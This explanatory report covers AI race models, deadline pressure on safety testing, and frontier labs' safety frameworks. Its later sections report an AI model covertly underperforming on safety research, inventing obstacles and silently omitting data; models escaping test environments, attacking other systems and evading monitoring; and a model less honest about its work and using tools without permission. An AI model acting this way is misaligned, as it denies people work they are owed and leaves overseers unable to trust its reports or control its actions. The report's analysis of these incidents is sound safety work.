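When every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. The runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If it holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. A larger lead therefore allows the leader to be more careful.

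The table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for one illustrative case, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this example and in most others. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take large risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Halving it to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when there are five teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own.

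Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge made the race more dangerous. In their model, the race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close also has a reason to take them. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own, or only their own, depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

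The percentages rest on the assumptions that each team makes a single choice, the race has one winner, and the prize is so large that nothing afterwards matters, so they are not forecasts. The insurer's software supplier isn't in such a race. Even frontier developers release new models repeatedly and can respond to what their competitors did last time.

### Whether developers have to race

Later models weaken the result about knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck affects who wins. In this model, public information about capabilities is less dangerous than private information, unless a small lead makes victory nearly certain. Rivals who learn they are close together still cut precautions, but the extra caution of rivals who learn they are far apart outweighs this. The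 paper's examples include the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The ability to respond to rivals matters too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, each has enough to lose that they keep pace with safety research without any government making them. At intermediate levels either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build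 up a larger lead before its competitor notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once and can't respond to a rival's later moves, which may partly explain why openness looks so much worse there.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, question whether developers have to race at all. Being first is not always an advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where it is an advantage, they see a collective action problem, in which all companies would prefer that everyone be careful but each gains by cutting corners. Suppose two developers each choose between full testing and a shortened version, with these payoffs for the first developer:

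| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests fully | 8 | 0 |
| Cuts testing | 10 | 2 |

Each developer does better by cutting testing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 8. If customers learn to recognise a poorly tested product and pay less for it, the payoff for cutting testing while the rival tests fully might fall from 10 to 7. In that case, full testing is the better choice when 8*p* > 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rival tests fully. This holds when *p* is above two thirds. If a loyal client also raises the payoff for being the only careful company from 0 to 1, a probability above one half is enough.

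These changes correspond to three of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, little to gain from exploiting them, and little to lose from being exploited. The other two are a large shared benefit when everyone is careful and a large shared loss when nobody is. Companies that face each other repeatedly also have a better chance of cooperating than the table suggests, since each can punish the other for cutting corners. They could agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete on everything else.

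Askell and colleagues also ask why pharmaceutical companies, which gain a lot from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In the release formula, these pressures would raise the company's saving per fault from $3,000 back towards $9,000. An industry can also partly police itself. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice, and it has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator backs the institute and can impose penalties.

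Other proposals change the prize or how the players see it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by the winner to share extremely large profits. Such a promise should work much like lower enmity, because a team would be less badly off if it lost. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a related model of two countries to argue that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

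In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives the most concrete numbers of any recent paper on the problem and is more pessimistic about restraint by one company. The model follows three developers from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. One cause of the difference is that each developer counts only its own third of the losses its speed imposes on the group, like the company in the earlier example that ignored two thirds of the harm. The other is the contest for the prize, to which Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk, averaging over the order in which the model removes the two causes.

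Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model provides only the comparison with these figures, which changes considerably with other plausible inputs. The result about a single cautious developer depends less on the exact figures. When only one of the three developers adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three. By that reasoning, most of the benefit of a step such as Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to delay training its next model would depend on competitors following.

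## What a fixed release date does to testing

Managers often set the release date in advance, in a contract or a launch plan, instead of calculating it with the release formulas. Testers then get whatever time the earlier work leaves over. They may run fewer tests, or start before the final version exists, and they have less time to work out what an odd result means. Developers postpone any repairs they can't finish by the release date. Anyone who reports a serious problem in the last week is in effect asking managers to miss a date they have promised.

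The number of faults left can grow much faster than the testing time shrinks. If the engineers building the insurer's assistant test it in weekly rounds, and each round removes half of the remaining faults, five rounds would leave about 3% of the faults. The three rounds they have after the insurer's delay would leave 12.5%, four times as many. Even 12.5% is optimistic, because the results of the last round arrive just before the launch, and the engineers must then either leave those faults in or fix them and launch a version that nobody has tested.

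### Experiments with hurried testers

People do not necessarily test badly when they are in a hurry. For an experiment in *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) asked students at a Finnish university to read a requirements document, write test cases for the product it described, and list any defects in the document. A typical defect was a missing rule for what a cash machine should do when it runs out of money.

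The students worked on a cash machine in one session and an online shop in the other. One group was under time pressure in the first session, and the other group in the second. To create the pressure, students' marks were multiplied by a factor that fell from 1.8 for finishing in five minutes to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85 minutes. The 54 students produced 97 sets of results.

| Average result | Under time pressure | Without time pressure |
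| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | about 4.33 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Judging by the averages, hurried students took roughly a third less time. Their test cases were just as good, and the small difference in defects found was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate drop. Students who took longer tended to find more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that hurrying led people to find fewer defects because it left them less time, not because it made them worse at finding them.

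Experience may matter too. Students who had worked in the software industry found more defects under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while the others found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.08), but if it is real, a company that staffs a late project with inexperienced testers makes its problem worse.

These results are encouraging for short, well-defined tasks, but nobody in the experiment had to wait for access to a database, investigate a strange result over several days or tell a manager that a launch should be postponed. The students could also take longer if they accepted a lower mark, but testers cannot take longer when the release date is fixed.

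In *More testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013) had 130 students test software by hand, some in a two-hour slot and others for as long as they needed. Five testers in two-hour slots, using 10 hours in total, found 71% more defects than one unhurried tester who used 9.9 hours. Each hurried tester found fewer defects than an unhurried one, so the advantage came from combining the work of five people. Mäntylä and colleagues pointed out in their later paper that the two groups did not work under equal conditions. Still, a company that can divide the testing among more people may be able to do a lot of it before a close deadline, if someone sorts out the duplicate reports.

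### Deadlines in software companies

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers. Among those that measured outcomes, seven found that time pressure made work more efficient, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it reduced efficiency. Nine found lower quality under pressure, and three found higher quality.

These counts record the direction of each result, however weak. The nine include the student experiment, whose small difference in defects could easily be chance, and two of the three opposite results are even weaker. Papers that found no effect may also have been harder to publish. The most reasonable reading is that moderate pressure usually speeds work up and often lowers quality somewhat. Heavy pressure may not even save time. In a study of 66 software projects, some budget pressure shortened projects,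 but too much lengthened them.

Testing suffers more than other work, partly because it absorbs earlier delays, as in the insurance project, and partly because rushed programmers produce worse work that needs more testing. In interviews covered by the review, developers said they worked harder under pressure but skipped code reviews, documentation and unit tests. In a survey of 226 people about reviews, 75% cited time pressure, the most common obstacle.

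A deadline may also change which faults remain. A study at one telecommunications company attributed 40% of defects to time pressure. The share was 70% for algorithms that were wrong or inefficient, but only 17% for functions that were missing or did not match the requirements. A slightly wrong algorithm may go unnoticed in a demonstration that would easily reveal a missing function. The percentages are partly a matter of opinion, because people who have just worked to a tight schedule may be quick to blame it.

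Some of the time that a deadline saves may be lost later. Most of the models that companies use to forecast project costs assume that compressing a schedule increases the total work, partly because skipped checks lead to repairs. The studies that found greater efficiency seem to contradict this, but an experiment that ends after two hours cannot measure later repairs. Kuutila and colleagues suggest that the findings differ partly because the gains appear in the short term and the extra work comes later.

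In one experiment in the review, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personally responsible for doing so. But managers may still ignore such reports. Researchers who followed an internet start-up for 19 months found that its decision-makers came to dismiss valid objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than correctly. Quick decisions had at first helped the company grow to a value of $125 million, but it later went bankrupt.

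One large software company found a partial remedy by following several weeks of ordinary development with a period of no assigned tasks, in which teams could deal with surprises and reconsider their plans. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better. For the insurer's assistant, an empty week before the launch might help more than scheduling tests for every day and assuming that the database will arrive on time.

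### Six months, one week, a few days

Frontier developers publish little about how many hours they spend on testing. Much of the available information comes from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers, and the most detailed accounts concern OpenAI.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, went through six months of safety testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of a Financial Times report. One person involved told the newspaper that the tests revealed dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A one-week test would have ended before then. But GPT-4 was new to its testers, and people who test its successors have a better idea of what to look for, so they might find the same capabilities in days. The two-month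 delay is therefore stronger evidence that new kinds of models need long tests than that every later version needs six months.

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. Members of the safety team felt pressured to fit a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into one week, according to The Decoder's summary of a Washington Post report. The company had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Post, whose article the Sun Journal reprinted.

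The party is weaker evidence, because companies plan parties in advance and OpenAI could have cancelled this one. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reports more important evidence from a member of the company's own preparedness team, who described the timing of the tests as "squeezed" and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI had not cut corners, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said the company had held back some multimedia features.

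The accounts from inside OpenAI agree that the release date put pressure on testing, but they differ on whether it made the tests worse. An outsider can't judge that without knowing what the team would have done with another month.

By April 2025, staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, according to eight people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One person who had tested o3 before its release blamed commercial demand for the hurry and called it reckless. With eight sources, the story is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But the sources were describing how much time testers had, which isn't enough to tell how many dangers the testers missed.

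The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had left out some tests. To learn what a determined criminal could get from a model, testers can train it further on specialised material, such as data on dangerous viruses, and measure how much more it can do. This requires time, custom data and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had reportedly carried them out only on older, less capable models. According to The Decoder, the safety report for OpenAI's o3-mini model included such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for such training, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

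Another complaint was that testers received *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved before its training was complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The danger is that later training adds an ability the tested copy lacked. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Early copies also have legitimate uses. In its account of external testing, OpenAI describes giving outside groups early checkpoints, and some models with fewer safeguards, so that they could measure underlying abilities.

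A developer could check whether two versions are nearly identical by running the same tests on both, provided the tests included enough tasks. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds on 10% of 200 dangerous tasks, and further training raises the true rate to 15%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/200) ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The five-point increase is only about one and a half standard errors, so the testers probably could not distinguish it from chance. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about one point, and they would almost certainly notice the increase. A deadline that leaves one day to test the final version may allow enough time for 2,000 tasks if a computer can mark the answers, but not if a biologist has to read them.

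City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* describes OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, so those companies may well face similar pressure. None of this shows that OpenAI tests less than they do.

### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's main defence in 2025 was that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. The argument is plausible, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and run many copies of a test at once. With automated tests, the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

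Automation shortens only the parts of testing that a computer can do. The rest includes recruiting experts, deciding whether an ambiguous answer would really help someone build a weapon, and agreeing on what to do about it. Suppose this work makes up a fifth of a six-month programme, and automation reduces everything else to almost no time. The programme still takes more than five weeks. For it to finish within one week, the work that depends on people would have to make up less than 4% of the original six months.

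This calculation is probably too strict. OpenAI can reuse tests from earlier models, and more people can test at the same time. Some of GPT-4's six months may also have been spent waiting. Outsiders can't tell how much of the saved time came from efficiency without knowing which steps the company automated and which it dropped.

Automation has also changed since 2025, and OpenAI's researchers now use AI models to write code for safety experiments as well as to run fixed tests. The thoroughness of the work therefore depends partly on the models. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

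To measure this, they prepared pairs of programming tasks with technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

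The researchers then removed certain attempts to see what might explain the difference. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports the results in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

| Attempts left in the comparison | Gap between the two versions |
| --- | --- |
| All attempts | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without attempts where Astra's written reasoning revealed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
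| Also without attempts where that reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Open refusals therefore explain little of the gap, which is much more strongly associated with ethical doubts. The gap grew by half when the researchers added an instruction to be careful. They found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, but they could not rule out motives that did not appear in the model's written reasoning.

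The practical problem for a testing team is much the same either way. Astra removed some test samples from a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. In another case, it left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention it. OpenAI's monitoring had missed most of the sessions in which researchers first noticed the behaviour. One project made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to another model. In a one-week test period, losing several days to invented obstacles is serious.

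Such cases seem uncommon in daily use. Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of employees' requests on safety and alignment, compared with 0.11% of their requests on capabilities. The true rates may be higher, because most of the gap in the experiment appeared without any such decision in the reasoning.

The study doesn't disprove OpenAI's defence from 2025, which concerned other models and probably simpler automation. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no gap, which suggests that the problem isn't inherent in using AI for this work. The 10% and 16% also measure progress on programming tasks, not the share of dangers that a safety test would find. But developers can no longer assume that an AI model has done all the safety work it appears to have done. They could count the test cases that actually ran, or have a different model repeat a sample, though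 both checks use some of the time that automation saves.

The case also shows how long it can take to understand a strange result. OpenAI first found the behaviour on 20 August, according to IT之家, and unveiled Astra on 3 September (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). When the study appeared, 11 weeks after the first observation, the researchers still had not established the cause. They knew that the gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during one stage of training. They had also found that an automatic grader used in training sometimes favoured quiet withholding over both open refusal and full completion, but they could not show that the grader was responsible. Delaying the launch by two weeks would probably not have given them enough time to find the cause, although OpenAI could have waited for the measurements if it had thought them important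 enough.

### The warnings at OpenAI in 2026

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they thought the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Models under test later broke out and attacked other organisations' systems. The Straits Times also ran the article, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

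This is stronger evidence than the earlier accounts of short test periods, because the reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the workers themselves, whom the newspaper did not name. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, according to the full text in DT Next.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for safety concerns. He said it kept developing its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not make the automation argument, which would not have addressed the employees' concern. They were worried about the conditions in which tests ran, and running more tests per day under those conditions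 could have increased the danger.

For the same reason, longer tests would not necessarily have prevented the attacks. Without better monitoring, they might have given the models more time to get out. The employees' warnings suggest improving the monitoring first and accepting whatever delay that caused. The executives' answer suggests that the release date was a reason not to do this.

Important warnings are also easier to recognise after a disaster. A large company receives many complaints about security, and journalists look for the ones that preceded the disaster. To judge how well executives handled warnings in general, one would also need to know about those that were not followed by a disaster and those that led to changes. The Times did report a wider pattern, in which employees had raised concerns for months and the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. But this part of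 the account also comes from employees who believed they had been right.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, according to DT Next. Unusual deadline pressure may have caused those incidents too, or such escapes may happen without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, though he thought other AI companies were not much better.

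### What happened when the date moved

In early August, after the attacks, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of Astra while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The day before, a US senator had written to OpenAI and Anthropic to demand more information about their security practices. In late September, OpenAI dropped a planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

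A frontier developer can therefore move a launch date. The attacks had made another failure much more damaging for OpenAI, through lost trust and possible regulation, which would justify a later date even on commercial grounds alone. Before a first serious failure, people who want a delay don't have this argument and can only predict that a failure will happen.

The schedule after the attacks gives a rough idea of how long acting on the employees' warnings might have delayed work. OpenAI says it paused certain frontier training for two weeks to isolate its systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. These delays lasted weeks rather than months, though engineers who already knew how the models had got out could probably work faster than those acting on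 a general warning.

The extra time did not fully solve the problem. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and gained access to the internet. A review then found other cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, according to DT Next. A few weeks of work on monitoring before July might have made the attacks less likely, or at least easier to detect, but it might not have prevented them.

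## Release criteria and who can stop a release

Engineers who ask for a delay have a stronger case if their managers agreed beforehand on what would justify one. A release criterion records that agreement. It consists of something to measure, a threshold, a person or committee that decides, and a rule for exceptions.

The insurer and the software firm could agree to test the assistant on 300 claims that nobody used in building it. The assistant would pass if it proposed the wrong payout on at most six of them and never quoted from another customer's file. The insurer's head of claims would decide whether it had passed. Only the insurer's chief executive could allow an exception, which would have to be in writing and include a date for fixing the problem and a limit on what the assistant may do until then.

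Six mistakes in 300 claims is 2%, but luck affects the result. An assistant that really gets 3% of claims wrong still has about a 20% chance of making six mistakes or fewer. If the firm may take the test three times with new claims, the same assistant has about a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³). Lowering the limit to three mistakes cuts its chance of passing on a single attempt to about 2%, but then an assistant that gets only 1% wrong fails about a third of the time. The two companies therefore need to agree on the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

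### How criteria fail

The firm and the insurer can each interpret a threshold such as "accurate enough for daily use" to suit themselves. Frontier developers have found that even carefully written thresholds can be too vague. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its safety framework, it admitted that its preset capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk of their helping to make weapons was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

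The less clear the threshold is, the more the decision depends on who applies it. If the software firm's project manager decides whether the assistant has passed, the manager knows that failing it will cost the firm $10,000 a week in penalties. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the final decision belongs to executives who are also responsible for revenue. This has some merit, since they can move staff to a safety problem and will have to answer for a disaster. But a delay costs them money this quarter, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may fall on other people.

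People can also change the criteria once they know, or nearly know, the result. Suppose the assistant makes nine mistakes, four of them on handwritten forms, and someone proposes leaving those forms out of the count. That is reasonable if the insurer will send all handwritten forms to people from now on, but if the assistant will still handle them, the change only makes a failure look like a pass.

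Anthropic has changed its rules several times in ways that made them easier to meet. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public log of such changes that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The policy at that time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk.

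Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

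All these changes have plausible reasons, and a company that could never correct a bad rule would probably do worse testing. But each time, the company was rewriting a rule it had to meet itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the new rule is better or just easier to meet.

### Three safety frameworks

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar ones. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

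| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Misuse, automated AI research, loss of control |
| What calls for stricter safeguards | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | A model reaches a capability threshold | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
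| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | Google's internal governance bodies |
| If a competitor releases without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | Anthropic has not committed to hold back | Google DeepMind may not adopt all the safeguards |

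OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development as well for one with Critical capability. OpenAI applied these rules in August 2026, when tests of its coming Astra model showed large advances in programming and hacking. The company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next morning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It applied the threshold cautiously, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed it. OpenAI unveiled Astra 27 days later, after strengthening its security.

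*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one but objects that the parts on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. It argues that without such a standard, the framework is not much of a commitment. The insurer would have the same problem with a contract that required a privacy filter but no test of whether the filter worked.

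OpenAI's clause about competitors attracted the most attention. According to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause less of a loophole, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

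Anthropic no longer does a full risk assessment for every release. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also separately analyses any model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. For internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis, so staff may be using the model before anyone outside the company can read the analysis.

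The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. If an important part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This safeguard is sensible because a company under pressure can nearly always find a less careful competitor.

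Employees and outsiders can object to a release but can't veto it. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report violations anonymously. The trust must approve the outside reviewers, and Anthropic must arrange a public or private review whenever the trust asks for one. Anthropic must also arrange a public review when a report on models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research leaves out important information.

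That threshold shows how hard such lines are to draw. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has seen without much help from AI, and automation is the probable cause. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they make a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9²).

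In November 2026 the research group METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers attributed much of the increase to AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. This closely resembles the threshold, but METR measured one kind of task and compared it with the previous year, when AI was already helping. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July, and acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Careful readers of METR's estimate could therefore disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

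Anthropic's commitments about competitors cover three situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model above the automated-research threshold, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try to match it, without necessarily delaying anything. None of these commitments applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it has not promised to.

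Google DeepMind likewise presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry, and makes its own adoption depend on what other developers do. All three companies have a reason to include such clauses, because a developer that holds back alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. But if each company can relax its rules when another does, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

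### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to apply certain safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. It also committed to pausing development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. At higher capability levels, most of the strictest safeguards are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone. It also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, such as finding unusual ways to secure its systems, and grades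 its own progress towards them. Anthropic describes these goals as ambitious but says they are not hard commitments.

Anthropic said it made the change partly because the thresholds were ambiguous. Another reason it gave was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so evidence of danger was not producing the government action it had hoped for. It also thought that one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at the highest levels. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

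Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. This is similar to the worry in the race models, and it could be true. It is also a convenient argument for a company to accept, since it would justify going ahead just when stopping would hurt the company most. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so its only evidence was a prediction about how its competitors would behave.

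Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it mattered, but argued that the company had broken promises people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments later. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, had anticipated this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published on the day of the change. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

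Karnofsky is right about the text, and a promise to apply safeguards that nobody knows how to build has little value. But Mowshowitz's point still matters for release decisions, because an employee who wanted to stop a release under the old policy could point to a written promise to pause. Under the new policy, the employee usually has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits.

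### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint said the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, and called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

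Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

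The model had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, which means giving up or taking shortcuts when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. If the insurance assistant cannot open a photograph of a repair bill, a lazy assistant guesses the amount and marks the claim as finished. One that persists too much finds a password in the customer's file and logs in to the repair company's website. A good one tells the handler that it could not read the bill and asks what to do. Developers who train a model mainly to finish tasks may stop it from guessing but make it more likely to log in without permission.

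An average score could hide this problem. Suppose a new model's score for persistence rises from 60 to 80 while its score for honesty falls from 95 to 85. Its average rises from 77.5 to 82.5, so a criterion based on the average would favour releasing it. A separate minimum of 90 for honesty would stop the release. Jain's explanation suggests OpenAI used something like separate minimums, because the reduction in laziness did not make up for the other results.

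However, Jain gave no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set the passing threshold before the tests or how far below it the model fell. Comparison with the previous version is not a demanding standard by itself, because that version, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes withheld effort from safety research without telling anyone.

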